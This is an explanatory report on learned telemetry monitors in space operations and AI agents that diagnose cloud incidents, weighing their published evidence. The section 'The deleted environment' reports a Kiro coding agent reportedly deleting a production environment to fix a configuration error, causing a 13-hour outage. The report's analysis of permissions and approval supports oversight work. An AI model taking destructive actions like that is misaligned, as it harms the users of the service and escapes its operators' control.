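Engineers may not want a monitor on their consoles even if it scores well on recorded telemetry. Space agencies have run learned monitors beside their ordinary tools since at least 2006. These monitors display a score or raise an alert, and people decide what to do. Most reports of their benefits come from the teams that built or used them.

### IMS and Orca on the Space Shuttle

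On the Space Shuttle, NASA used IMS, which represents normal behaviour as boxes, together with a related tool, Orca. Orca scores a reading by its average distance from the most similar readings, so it can find outliers within an archive, whereas IMS gives every reading in its own training data a score of zero. Iverson and colleagues sometimes used Orca to clean an archive before training IMS on it.

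Hundman and colleagues report that on mission STS-115 in 2006, the two tools detected every anomaly that NASA's engineers had identified but also flagged many harmless events. They give no counts. NASA Spinoff's *Inductive System Monitors Tasks* (2008) describes the work on that flight and two others more favourably. IMS searched data from impact sensors in the Shuttle's wings for signs of damage during launch. It confirmed the analysts' findings and flagged further events, which they then investigated.

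Some of those further events may be the ones that Hundman and colleagues count as false alarms. Neither account states how much time they took or whether any of them mattered, so it is unclear whether they were worth investigating. The perfect recall also needs some caution because it was measured against the engineers' own list, and an impact that both the engineers and the software missed would not have counted as a miss.

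### Columbia's last launch, reanalysed

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Flight controllers first noticed a sign of the damage in the telemetry during re-entry, more than two weeks after the impact. *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics* (Iverson, 2005) tested whether the Inductive Monitoring System (IMS) could have found a sign earlier.

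Iverson used four temperature sensors in each wing and trained a separate model for each wing on ten earlier Columbia launches. Because air temperature varied between launches, the models used three of the temperatures relative to the fourth. On the final launch, the right wing's score stayed well below the caution level. The left wing's score began to climb sharply soon after the impact and reached nearly three times the right wing's.

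This is fairly good evidence that the launch telemetry contained a sign of the damage, since the right wing went through the same ascent and showed no such change. It is much weaker evidence that IMS would have warned anyone in time. Iverson knew which wing had been hit and when, and could choose sensors accordingly. During a real mission, controllers would have had to monitor many groups of sensors, each of which could raise false alarms.

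The caution level was also fairly low. Iverson set it at about two standard deviations of the distances found in normal data, and expected about 4% of normal readings to exceed it. At four readings a second, about ten normal readings a minute would exceed it for each wing. A lasting rise like the left wing's should be much rarer, but Iverson does not report how often the ten earlier launches would have produced one. Even a correct alert would have shown only that temperatures in the left wing were unusual, and engineers would still have had to work out that the heat shield was damaged.

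### From trial to daily use on the Space Station

IMS took about two years to go from a trial to certified use in the International Space Station's control room. In an October 2007 interview with NASA Tech Briefs, Iverson said the software was already running on the console of the controllers who keep the station correctly oriented, but they did not yet use it for decisions because NASA had not finished certifying it. Certification involved checking that the program behaved as intended with different inputs and ran properly on the control room's computers. Controllers also evaluated it, but Iverson did not mention any test of how many faults it would miss.

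NASA then developed a general version called AMISS, which controllers can apply to any set of channels. Its monitors for the station's cooling system passed certification in June 2009, and Iverson and colleagues reported in 2012 that the monitors had been in continuous use since installation. The software also monitors the large gyroscopes that turn the station. Once a second, it compares each gyroscope with a model specific to that gyroscope, plots the resulting score and alerts controllers to large deviations.

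Much of the evidence for early warnings comes from archived data. IMS found signs of one gyroscope's failure nearly 15 hours in advance, according to NASA Spinoff. AMISS found signs of wear in a backup unit that measures the station's rotation several months before controllers took it out of operation, according to NASA. After seeing that result, the controllers asked for a live version of AMISS. These tests do not show how often similar signs appeared in units that kept working.

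IMS also found a fault in a live ground trial in 2011, when NASA installed it in a mock space habitat in the Arizona desert and trained it there on a small amount of data. Within a day of starting to monitor the habitat, it detected a data network failure that the operators had overlooked until they heard about the result. In another live trial, IMS monitored the fuelling of a Shuttle before mission STS-134. Nothing significant went wrong and its scores stayed normal, which is mild evidence of a low false-alarm rate but does not show how often IMS misses faults.

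NASA later built an add-on, the Meta Monitoring System, to help users judge whether a deviation is temporary or systemic. Deviation scores are hard to interpret and can lead to false alarms, according to Tech Briefs.

### The SMAP pilot

In October 2017, SMAP's operations engineers began a pilot of the LSTM monitor developed by Hundman and colleagues. It checked over a million values a day, across more than 700 channels, as they arrived from the satellite. Its developers retrained it every three days. It found several confirmed anomalies, but Hundman and colleagues considered false alarms a major obstacle to making it central to the engineers' work. The engineers were reluctant to change procedures that already worked. The published account does not include the number of alarms they received or the number that were false.

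Hundman and colleagues measured a precision of 87.5% on recorded data, which was too optimistic for operations because the test was set up as if every channel had an anomaly every five days. That would mean 140 anomalies a day across 700 channels, but the 69 SMAP anomalies in the test came from only 28 incident reports.

To reduce false alarms in the pilot, Hundman and colleagues gave precision more weight when they tuned the monitor, and they ignored low-severity alarms from channels that raised too many. Both changes probably made the monitor miss more real anomalies, but the team did not publish the pilot's recall. They also wanted to give the monitor more detailed information about commands before extending it to less routine missions such as Curiosity.

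### Curiosity's radio system

*MSL Telecom Automated Anomaly Detection* (Mukai, Towfic and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor that the team operating Curiosity's radio equipment uses daily. The team reported that the monitor reduced their workload by 90% and made detection more reliable.

One part of the monitor detects slow changes by comparing the daily minimum, maximum and mean of temperatures, currents, voltages and radio power with values from previous Martian years. This accounts for seasonal changes while still revealing gradual wear. The other part uses principal components analysis to check how a signal changes over minutes or hours. It flags a signal for human review if the usual patterns explain too little of its variation (a high reconstruction error), or if the signal follows those patterns to an improbable extent. The latter check can catch faults that reconstruction error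 misses, such as two linked temperatures that both rise far too high. The team also kept its fixed limits.

Several differences might explain why this monitor was easier to adopt than the one for SMAP. It covers a single subsystem, so fewer channels can raise false alarms. At the rate in the SMAP test, 700 channels would produce about 23 false alarms a day, while 40 channels would produce one or two. The people who review the flags also specialise in that equipment and can compare its behaviour with the same season in earlier years.

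The two teams also judged success differently. The radio team compared its workload with what it had been before automation, whereas SMAP's engineers had to fit new alarms around procedures they already trusted. If a monitor replaces ten hours of reading charts with one hour of checking flags, a team's workload falls by 90% even if every flag is false. This is a real benefit only if the monitor catches the faults that people would have found by reading the charts.

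The 90% figure comes from the team itself, and the abstract does not give how many hours were saved or how many faults the monitor missed. Some of the saving may come from the system's automated status reports rather than from better detection.

### Daily and weekly checks in Europe

Flight control engineers at the European Space Agency (ESA) check the results of a learned monitor every day. According to ESA's *Novelty Detection*, the monitor found some anomalies long before the fixed limits did, and others that the limits missed.

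The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has used a monitor called ATHMoS on two satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, since 2022. Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*, report that it analyses more than 1,000 channels in daily batches. It uses one model trained on the past year of data and retrained weekly, and another trained on the past month and retrained daily. DLR excludes high-priority anomalies that the software has already detected from the training data, but a slow fault that never produces a high-priority alarm could still enter the training data for both models.

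Many false alarms had ordinary causes. The original smoothing method distorted regular signals at the edges of each period, so the monitor flagged healthy position readings. A different method almost eliminated this problem. Counters, which normally only increase, also caused false alarms until DLR gave them their own rules.

Engineers can mark a harmless detection as normal. After someone has verified the change, the software includes that detection in the next training run. This works only if there are enough similar examples, so a manoeuvre that happens once a year may keep raising alarms. DLR is developing a separate program that compares new detections with those engineers already marked as harmless.

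Helmsauer and colleagues write that ATHMoS detected all relevant anomalies in the period they analysed, but they do not say how many there were or how they decided which were relevant. Engineers can record missed anomalies on an internal wiki, so DLR may have unpublished evidence about misses.

### Sentinel-3 and the loose thermometer

EUMETSAT, which operates Europe's weather satellites, includes machine-learning monitors in routine reports for several missions, but only for selected telemetry channels. Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM*, tested two monitors on the Sentinel-3 satellites, which observe the oceans and land. One measured how far readings were from the most similar past readings and produced weekly reports, and the other was an autoencoder. The team did not run them on all 46,000 channels because that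 would have overloaded the people checking the results.

Trollope and colleagues call a monitor "paranoid" if it often flags behaviour that an engineer would consider normal. Suppose a monitor raises 20 alarms: 3 for anomalies, 15 for new but harmless behaviour and 2 for readings that are not unusual. Its precision in detecting new behaviour, including anomalies, is 90%. But an engineer would consider 17 of the 20 flagged readings normal, so its paranoia is 85% and its precision in detecting anomalies is 15%.

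Harmless alarms can lead people to miss a fault, as happened with Sentinel-3A. In November 2020 a temperature sensor on the outside of the spacecraft began to give wrong readings, apparently because it had come loose. When Trollope and colleagues analysed the sensor's record, the monitor flagged the change from the start. Conventional monitoring had revealed the problem only on 16 May 2022, when the readings changed dramatically.

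Trollope and colleagues doubt that the earlier warning would have helped. The readings soon returned to their usual range, and satellites often warm slightly as they age, so an engineer would probably have dismissed the alarm. The engineer might then have added the wrong readings to the training data, which would have made the monitor accept similar ones later. The team might still not have recognised the fault until May 2022, 18 months after the software detected it.

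The team reduced the number of harmless alarms by giving the monitors more information. If an instrument's cooling stops, for example, temperatures can change throughout the satellite and trigger a flood of alarms that hides the cause. Engineers therefore specify which channels influence others, and the software ignores the affected channels once it has flagged the one that influences them, which is a simple form of root-cause localisation. The software can also read the operations schedule and ignore expected changes during planned work. Both methods could hide an unrelated fault that appears in an ignored channel at the same time.

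Trollope and colleagues did not report precision and recall because they had chosen noisy channels and known anomalies, and had changed one monitor's settings during the trial, so the figures would not have represented normal operations. Without these figures, it is hard to judge how much the changes helped.

### Agents, satellite fleets and onboard trials

According to Hundman and colleagues, operators in Japan used the diagnostic program ISACS-DOC on the Hayabusa, Nozomi and Geotail missions. It was an expert system, which applies rules based on specialists' knowledge, so its use is not evidence that learned monitors work.

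The Canadian company Calian is developing a monitor for its satellite operations centre. *Detecting and Classifying Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence* (Qian, DeJong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a detector that needs no labelled faults with classifiers that learn each type of fault as examples accumulate. The classifiers sort anomalies by the response they require. In the vendor's own comparison, the combination performed better than either part alone, but the study did not measure the benefit to operators.

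*Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (Chou, Locke and Soldan, 2025) describes an agent-based prototype for NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft. The prototype is designed to find anomalies in the antennas and transmitters, rate their severity and use a language model to explain them. Engineers can correct its judgements. It is also meant to write reports and suggest repairs for people to consider. It cannot yet monitor the equipment in real time, because it works on stored data and a program has to extract the transmitter readings from daily emails.

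Operators of large satellite fleets may have thousands of spacecraft to monitor. In *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System*, Di, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe SpaceHMchat, a language-model assistant they built to help with this. They tested it on a ground-based copy of a satellite's power system, into which they could inject 17 types of fault. They report over 90% precision in localising faults. They also report a success rate of over 99% for anomaly detection, but this measures how often the assistant called the detection software correctly, not how often that software found a fault. They left control with people because space missions are important and expensive.

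In September 2026, Alcarria and colleagues called their monitor, which is retrained monthly, "deployment-ready". But they had tested it only on recorded telemetry from two ESA missions, and on one of them it was in alarm for about a fifth of the time when telemetry was normal.

Engineers have also tried to run monitors on the spacecraft itself. Deep Space 1 carried a neural network that learned alarm limits, but limited memory and computing power restricted it to ten temperature sensors. IMS later monitored ten major components on a ground replica of the TacSat-3 satellite's computer, using less than 1% of the processor's capacity. The package that included IMS could also recommend a recovery action to the flight software, so it came closer to acting on faults than the monitors in control rooms did. DLR planned to launch an onboard version of ATHMoS on a small satellite in 2026 and evaluate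 it in 2027. Helmsauer and colleagues note that fast onboard detection had proved difficult in SESAM, a French experiment.

### Counting missed faults

Operators can count false alarms by investigating each alarm and recording what they find, but they can count missed faults only if they learn about them in some other way. None of these accounts of learned monitors in regular use gives a missed-fault rate for live operations. Hundman and colleagues found that neither SMAP nor Curiosity recorded the precision and recall of its existing alarms, so the operators had no baseline for judging a new monitor.

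*Automated Data Accountability for Missions in Mars Rover Data*, by Alimo, Sam and colleagues, assessed an existing dashboard that monitored Curiosity's data transmissions rather than spacecraft faults. The dashboard automatically identified 55% of 1,260 incomplete transmissions, but a quarter of the transmissions it flagged had arrived in full. Analysts could need several hours to diagnose an incomplete transmission and request the data again.

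Alimo and colleagues also tested possible replacements on recorded data. A neural network trained on transmissions from all the Mars orbiters together found 52% of the incomplete ones, slightly fewer than the dashboard found. Treating the orbiters separately raised recall to 78%. They could measure recall because people can check afterwards whether a transmission arrived in full. A slow component failure is harder to confirm because nobody can inspect the spacecraft.

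## Monitors and diagnostic agents in use on cloud services

Engineers can usually work out what caused a cloud outage once it is over, so a company can check its diagnostic software against the cause they found. Several companies have published results for systems they use or sell. The companies measure different things, and nearly all the figures come from the system's builder or its customers.

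Microsoft's RCACopilot, an early system, first ran data-collection steps that engineers had written for each type of alert. A language model then used similar past incidents to assign the incident to a category of root cause. Its published accuracy in choosing the category was up to 77% on a year of Microsoft incidents. Engineers may still have to locate the specific fault after learning its category, for example by finding out which disk is full.

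In 2024 Meta described software that looks for the code change behind a failure. Simple rules cut thousands of recent changes to a few hundred, and a language model ranked those and suggested five. Meta tested the software on past investigations into its web code, using only the information available when each one began. The change that caused the failure was somewhere among the five suggestions in 42% of cases.

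### One alarm at 2:33 in the morning

Newer systems use agents that choose their own queries. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, describes one that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service. Kiro sends customers' requests to language models from several companies, hosted in several regions. Each model has its own alarms for errors, delays and other problems.

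The agent runs on Kiro's own command-line program. Engineers give it operating rules and access to logs, tickets and code. They also give it 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation. The agent starts with only an index of the playbooks and opens one when a ticket matches it, because loading them all would fill its working memory with instructions for alarms that had not gone off.

At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because one model's responses were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and another program started an agent session to investigate it. A drop in availability can come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a faulty release or a badly set alarm. The evidence for each may be in a different log or account, so the agent has to use the result of one query to choose the next. The agent first measured and classified the problem, then tried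 to rule out explanations. It could read data in Amazon's cloud accounts but could not change anything there. Each claim it posted on the ticket linked to the query behind it.

After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, the ticket had a diagnosis, a statement that customers were affected and a recommended next action. The on-call engineer read the evidence and gave a one-sentence instruction. But the diagnosis left two possible causes, a software bug and a problem with scaling capacity, and Somarouthu does not report which was correct or how long the repair took. The reported time is therefore the time taken to narrow the fault to two possible causes, which is still useful at an hour when, according to Somarouthu, a human investigation would not have started.

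A week earlier, the agent had investigated an alarm that seemed to indicate a capacity shortage across a whole model. It matched each error to the server group that handled the request and traced 96.5% of the errors to two groups. It then checked whether the groups had unequal quotas and found a bug in another team's software. An engineer could have done the same, but probably not during an incident on a weekend night, with data spread over dozens of accounts.

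For difficult judgements, the system asks models from three companies the same question and collects more evidence if they disagree. It adds engineers' corrections to every later session, which saves them from correcting the same mistake again but can also spread a bad lesson. The software that stores these lessons once accepted whatever text was pending.

Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The other 3.1% make changes, and engineers can require approval for those. These percentages describe the agent's workload better than its risk, because a single harmful change can cause an outage.

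### Learning from 1,300 incidents

Kiro's agent relies on playbooks that engineers write or review. Microsoft's SuperDRI, which helps the teams that run the company's cloud databases, instead extracts its procedures from past incidents, according to Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues in *SuperDRI*. The name refers to the "designated responsible individual", Microsoft's term for an on-call engineer.

Language-model agents read a year of tickets from more than 1,300 incidents, including the engineers' notes, queries and solutions. The agents then built a graph of this information with over 10,000 nodes. Some nodes are problems, such as queries timing out, and others are actions, such as a particular database query or a restart. Links show which problem caused another, which action resolved a problem and which action usually came next.

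When a new incident arrives, SuperDRI finds the part of the graph that resembles it and chooses a promising action. It writes the query, runs it on current telemetry and uses the result to choose the next action. If nothing in that part of the graph fits, it tries another part. An engineer can add missing knowledge to the graph, and later runs will use it.

SuperDRI's telemetry queries are read-only, and its tools run with the permissions of whoever requested the investigation, so engineers cannot use it to reach data they could not reach themselves. Without the read-only rule, relying on the requester's permissions would be weak protection, because on-call engineers often have permission to make serious changes.

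Zhu and colleagues tested SuperDRI on 61 incidents kept out of the graph. It reached a mitigation, an action that should stop the harm, in more than 90% of them. With so few cases, 55 successes out of 61 would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 80% to 95%. Engineers had already resolved these incidents, so the test could not show that the agent's mitigations would have worked. On average, the agent matched 2.39 of the experts' actions per incident, but how large a share that is depends on how many actions the experts took.

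### Atlassian's ranked hypotheses

Engineers at Atlassian, a software company that runs hundreds of microservices, describe their diagnostic system in an article published by the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026). The system follows a fixed sequence of steps rather than using a language-model agent to search, so an engineer can trace how it reached each score.

The system first uses traces to map which services call each other, then keeps the part of the map connected to the failure, typically tens of services. Separate detectors look for unusual metrics, calls and log messages. The metric detectors use simple statistics, including the median absolute deviation, because these worked well and engineers could easily find the cause of a false alarm.

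The software then groups anomalies that occurred within about five minutes of each other. For N anomalies at times t, it scores how closely they cluster:

S_temporal = (1 / N(N − 1)) × Σ exp(−|t_i − t_j| / τ)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different anomalies, and τ sets how quickly the score falls as the time between anomalies grows. Suppose a database starts producing errors at 15:24:00, the service that calls it times out at 15:24:30, and the front page fails at 15:25:00. If τ is 60 seconds, the score is 0.53. If successive anomalies were two minutes apart, it would be 0.10.

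Anomalies close together in time can be causes or effects, so the software starts from the service with the most severe anomaly and searches along the map for others that failed earlier. It scores each possible path by the severity of the anomalies, the strength of the connections between services and the time between failures. In the web shop with the full disk, it would start from checkout and could move to the database. The search depends on precise timing, which metrics recorded once a minute may not provide. A root cause with only a mild anomaly also lowers the average score of its path.

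The engineer receives a ranked list of hypotheses. Each includes the suspected service, the path of the failure, the evidence at each step and a short explanation. The confidence of 0.87 in Atlassian's sample explanation is a weighted sum of the time and path scores, not the probability that the hypothesis is right. Atlassian records whether engineers accept, reject or change each hypothesis, so it could test how often those with that score are correct, but the article gives no accuracy figures or time savings.

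The software initially created a new hypothesis each time a failure recurred, so a fault pattern that recurred 100 times in an incident could create 100 entries and hide any other explanation. It now combines them into one entry with a count. A related assistant can recommend rolling back a release or switching off a feature, and people decide whether to do it.

### Commercial agents and their time savings

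Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft sell agents that companies can connect to their own systems. Both agents investigate alerts using metrics, logs, traces, code and records of recent releases. AWS DevOps Agent reports a likely root cause and a plan for fixing it, and recommends ways to prevent similar incidents. Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent can also carry out some repairs.

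In its launch announcement, AWS reports that preview customers saw up to 75% lower average repair times, 80% faster investigations and 94% root-cause accuracy. It does not say who judged the accuracy, on how many incidents, or whether "up to" applies to all three figures. If customers judged an answer after reading the agent's explanation, they might have counted a persuasive wrong answer as correct.

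AWS also reports that Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes with the agent, instead of an estimated two hours. The agent traced the disruption to the settings of one program and found relevant internal documentation that the team had not known about. AWS says an investigation at Zenchef, a restaurant software company, took 20 to 30 minutes instead of an estimated one to two hours. Both time savings rest on guesses, because nobody investigated the same incidents without the agent.

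Another customer quoted by AWS reports that its average repair time for infrastructure incidents fell from 9.07 to 3.25 hours. This is better evidence than an estimate for one incident, but other changes may have contributed to the drop. The customer connected the agent to its logs, monitoring, tickets and code at the same time, which might have helped people too. A run of easier incidents could also have lowered the average.

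Microsoft has published more figures about its own use of Azure SRE Agent, but they are hard to reconcile:

| Date | Incidents | Working time saved |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | | Over 20,000 hours so far |
| March 2026 | Over 35,000 "mitigated" | Over 20,000 hours every month |
| April 2026 | Over 35,000 "handled autonomously" in nine months | Over 50,000 hours in nine months |
| August 2026 | Over 1.5 million "processed", up to 50% resolved without people | |

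The first row comes from vyomnagrani's *Reimagining AI Ops with Azure SRE Agent* (2025), the second from Microsoft's launch announcement, and the third from AbdulAziz's *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (2026). Savings of 20,000 hours a month would total 180,000 in nine months, so the March and April figures are consistent only if the monthly rate had recently risen. The August figures, from Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), imply about 43 times as many incidents as in April. The agent was in use on more than 3,000 internal services by then, but "processed" probably also covers lighter work than "handled autonomously".

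FORSMILE's *Microsoftの運用AI「Azure SRE Agent」* (2026), an analysis on a Japanese company's blog, points out that Microsoft does not define "handled autonomously", which could mean that the agent fixed the problem or only that it investigated and proposed a fix. An engineer quoted by AbdulAziz praises the agent's help with requests for larger quotas, which engineers previously handled by hand. If such requests count as incidents, part of the saving comes from automating administrative work.

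The most dramatic improvement AbdulAziz reports is for Azure App Service, which hosts web applications. Time to mitigation there fell to 3 minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours when people worked alone. As FORSMILE notes, Microsoft does not state whether the two figures cover the same kinds of incident, or whether the 3 minutes is also an average. Forty hours would be very long for an outage that customers notice, so the earlier average may include minor problems that waited in a queue. If the agent handles mostly simple incidents and leaves the hard ones to people, its times will look short even if it saves little time on each incident. Across Microsoft, the April figures average about 1.4 working hours saved per incident.

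For another service, Azure Container Apps, the agent produced root-cause analyses for more than 90% of incidents, and engineers responded positively to 89% of those analyses. If every analysis had been rated, engineers would have found the agent helpful in roughly 80% of all incidents. An analysis that names the wrong cause can still contain a useful clue, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy.

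The next table compares the five current systems. A dash means that the company's account gives no figure.

| System | Output | What it may do | Share of incidents covered | Reported effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro's triage agent | Diagnosis and next action, with evidence | Read cloud accounts; other changes can need approval | — | One diagnosis in under 14 minutes |
| SuperDRI | Findings and a mitigation | Run read-only queries with the user's permissions | — | — |
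| Atlassian's system | Ranked hypotheses | Diagnose only | — | — |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Root cause and repair plan | Investigate and recommend | — | Up to 75% shorter repairs |
| Azure SRE Agent | Root cause and proposed or completed repair | Make changes, with or without approval for each | Over 90% for one service | 40.5 hours to 3 minutes for another service |

No outside party measured any of these results. Bi and colleagues independently tested general coding agents, and the best run ranked the right component first in 88.9% of cases, but the test used recorded failures and did not include these five systems. A customer could get better evidence by having the agent investigate half of incoming incidents, chosen at random so that it doesn't get only the easy ones, and comparing repair times with the other half.

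### An Anthropic engineer's experience

Alex Palcuie works on keeping Anthropic's Claude models available to users. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk at the QCon London conference, he said that Claude could not yet replace people on call. His employer sells the model, so he had little commercial reason to understate its abilities. However, his account is one engineer's experience, mostly with models that have since been replaced.

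Palcuie found Claude far better than people at collecting evidence. On New Year's Eve, he asked it to investigate rising errors on one of Anthropic's models. Claude found a bug in the image-processing code, then noticed that about 200 accounts were triggering it by sending exactly 22 images each. They belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts with similar email addresses, all created at around the same time. Claude concluded that the errors came from fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and not called in the team that deals with account abuse.

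Claude did worse when it had to identify causes. As a language model processes a prompt, its servers store intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to repeat the work for every new word. If the servers lose this cache, they must process many prompts again. On Palcuie's graphs, requests then roughly double when errors appear. The lost cache caused the extra requests, but Claude repeatedly concluded that customers were sending more and advised adding servers.

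Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. He could add a note about lost caches to its instructions, but he expected it to make the same kind of mistake in other situations. New team members could easily believe the wrong explanation, because the graph seems to support it. Kiro's 2:33 diagnosis similarly left open whether the problem was a bug or capacity. In Lu and colleagues' tests, failed agents also often blamed the most prominent symptom or confused the calling service with the one it called.

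Claude also tended to settle on one root cause when it wrote post-incident reports. A release may have triggered an outage, for example, but a report should also explain why nobody had tested the backup database. Claude could not know such history unless somebody had written it down. Palcuie's team now has Claude mark uncertain passages, and does not treat a report as final until a person has resolved them. Otherwise a wrong explanation could enter the company's records and mislead a later investigation.

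Anthropic has given Claude a larger role in a narrower task. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the company's automated software tests fail. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. A wrong diagnosis of a test failure delays developers but is less likely to interrupt a service customers are using.

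### When an agent can change the system

A wrong diagnosis from a read-only agent wastes an engineer's time, but if the agent can also act, the mistake may cause a second outage. Restarting a healthy service interrupts its users and may erase evidence held in memory. Deleting a database can be permanent. Rolling back a release is usually reversible, but the older version may not be able to read data the newer one saved.

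The accuracy an agent needs therefore depends on the action it takes. The earlier break-even calculation assumed that a correct diagnosis saved 30 minutes. The next table extends it to three wrong actions, using invented figures for the time lost to each.

| Wrong action | Time lost | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a healthy service | 5 minutes | 14% |
| Roll back a harmless release | 20 minutes | 40% |
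| Delete an environment that takes 13 hours to rebuild | 780 minutes | 96% |

An agent that is right 88.9% of the time would meet the first two thresholds but not the third. If the deleted data had no backup, even 96% would be far too low.

In review mode, according to Microsoft, Azure SRE Agent proposes an action and waits for approval. In autonomous mode, sub-agents that the customer has approved in advance can restart services, add computing capacity or roll back failed releases by themselves. These actions are fairly easy to reverse, but customers can allow many others. Microsoft states that the agent can automate any operation available through Azure's command-line tool, which includes deletions.

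msandbu (2026), in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*, adds that the sub-agents share one identity, although each can have its own setting. Permissions on Azure belong to an identity. If one sub-agent needs permission to restart databases, the others would presumably have it too, and only their instructions and settings would stop them from using it.

Human approval helps only if the person understands what the action will do. In a Microsoft demonstration, a web application failed because its database no longer accepted connections from the public internet. The agent proposed allowing them again and adding a firewall rule, and a person approved this with a click, which fixed the application. But in a real company, a security team might have blocked public access on purpose, and the same repair would expose the database. The agent also ended runaway processes that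 were overloading a machine. Ending them would be harmful if one were doing important work.

An engineer woken at night may approve an agent's plausible proposal without checking it. Palcuie worries that engineers will also lose the skill to judge proposals if agents handle the easier incidents that people used to learn on. Microsoft's *Introducing Azure SRE Agent in Azure Managed Grafana* describes a November 2026 preview that puts the agent beside the team's usual charts, so engineers can look at the telemetry before they approve the agent's next action. However, tampered telemetry can mislead both the agent and the engineer.

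### The deleted environment

The best-known case of harm involves Kiro, used as a coding tool with access to a live system. In *I Gave an AI Agent My Deploy Keys for 30 Days*, Kowalski, a developer repeating the story second-hand, writes that Kiro deleted an entire production environment to fix a configuration error, causing a 13-hour outage. The story became public in February 2026, when the Financial Times reported on a December 2025 outage at AWS.

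Amazon disputed the explanation, attributing the disruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and not to AI. It also said that the disruption affected a single service in one region. No outside investigator has published a full reconstruction, so accounts of the sequence of decisions rely on press reports and Amazon's reply.

Both explanations can be true, because an agent can choose a destructive repair and loose access controls can let it go ahead. As Amazon's reply implies, a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. But companies often give experienced engineers broad permissions because they trust the engineers not to use most of them, and that trust may not be justified for an agent. Read-only accounts like those of Kiro's triage agent would have blocked the deletion whatever the agent had concluded.

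After an accident like this, engineers need to know why the agent acted. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026) recommends a permanent record of every action, covering the data the agent received, the rules in force, the model version, the explanations it rejected and the outcome. This record can help engineers work out whether the diagnosis, the permissions or the approval went wrong.

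AWS is also trying to prevent harmful actions without asking a person to approve each one. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that AWS Greenlight, released in preview on 1 December 2026, lets a company write limits for its agents and uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them. Most businesses still have people review important decisions, which many users feel defeats the purpose of automation. A proof can cover far more situations than a set of tests, but only for the rules the company has written. A rule against deleting production environments could prevent another 13-hour outage of this kind, but it would not stop an agent that is allowed to restart services from restarting the wrong one.

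## Incident archives and surveys of engineers

Cloud companies keep records of their incidents, including those that customers noticed before the company did. An archive of these records covers far more faults than a company's account of one success, and the faults occurred naturally rather than in an experiment.

### Who noticed first

Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Is Better Than Cure*, studied a year of incidents in 306 Microsoft services. Monitors reported 96.7% of them, and customers or engineers reported most of the rest.

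That figure is not the monitors' recall, because the archive includes every incident that a monitor opened, even if nobody investigated it. Suppose monitors opened 967 of 1,000 incidents and people reported the other 33. If engineers ignored 90% of the monitors' reports because they were trivial, about 130 incidents would remain, and monitors would have found only about 75% of those.

Monitoring did much worse on severe incidents. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examined severe failures of a large Microsoft service. Satarin's 2023 talk on the study breaks down 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams, the company's chat and meeting software. The counts in the table were calculated from the percentages.

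| Why monitoring failed to detect the incident | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It did not fail | 79 | 52.0% |
| A monitor had a bug | 16 | 10.5% |
| There was no monitor | 13 | 8.6% |
| The telemetry did not cover the problem | 13 | 8.6% |
| Monitoring could not detect this kind of problem | 7 | 4.6% |
| The cause lay outside the service | 6 | 4.0% |
| Unclear | 18 | 11.8% |

Detection therefore worked in 52% of these incidents, or 64% if it also worked in all the unclear ones. The two studies cover different services, so the 96.7% and 52% figures cannot be compared precisely. Some gap is still expected, because an incident that no monitor catches early has more time to become severe.

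### Why monitors missed incidents

Ganatra and colleagues also analysed 579 repairs that Microsoft teams made to their monitoring after severe incidents. GPT-3.5 suggested categories for about two-thirds of the repairs, and people checked its suggestions. The last column shows how many of the incidents in each category became outages.

| Problem that the repair addressed | Share of repairs | Led to an outage |
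|---|---|---|
| No monitor, although the telemetry existed | 40% | 26% |
| Missing or unsuitable telemetry | 18% | 20% |
| Wrong alarm rule | 13% | 41% |
| Monitor covered too little | 10% | 35% |
| Bug in the monitor's settings | 6% | 27% |
| Other, mainly poor documentation | 6% | 43% |
| Not a monitoring problem | 6% | – |

A learned monitor that watched every channel might have caught some of the incidents in the first row, because the data existed. It could not have helped where telemetry was missing. Even in the first row, 45% of the new monitors checked for behaviour specific to one service, which a general detector might not recognise as wrong. Only about 2% of all repairs changed a threshold, although much of the research on detectors tries to improve thresholds.

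These shares describe what teams chose to fix, which may differ from what went wrong. Adding a monitor is an obvious response to a missed incident, so a team might add one even if a better rule on an existing monitor could have caught the problem.

In many outages, a monitor had already reported a less severe incident. The on-call engineer did not act on it because no guide explained what the alarm meant. These outages would appear as successful detections in an archive that recorded only whether an alarm went off.

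### What delayed the repairs

Ganatra and colleagues found that incidents reported by customers took on average 10.7 times as long to detect as those reported by monitors, and 3.75 times as long to mitigate, after removing the most extreme 5% of cases at each end. Better monitoring would probably not close the whole gap, because unusual faults are harder both to detect and to repair.

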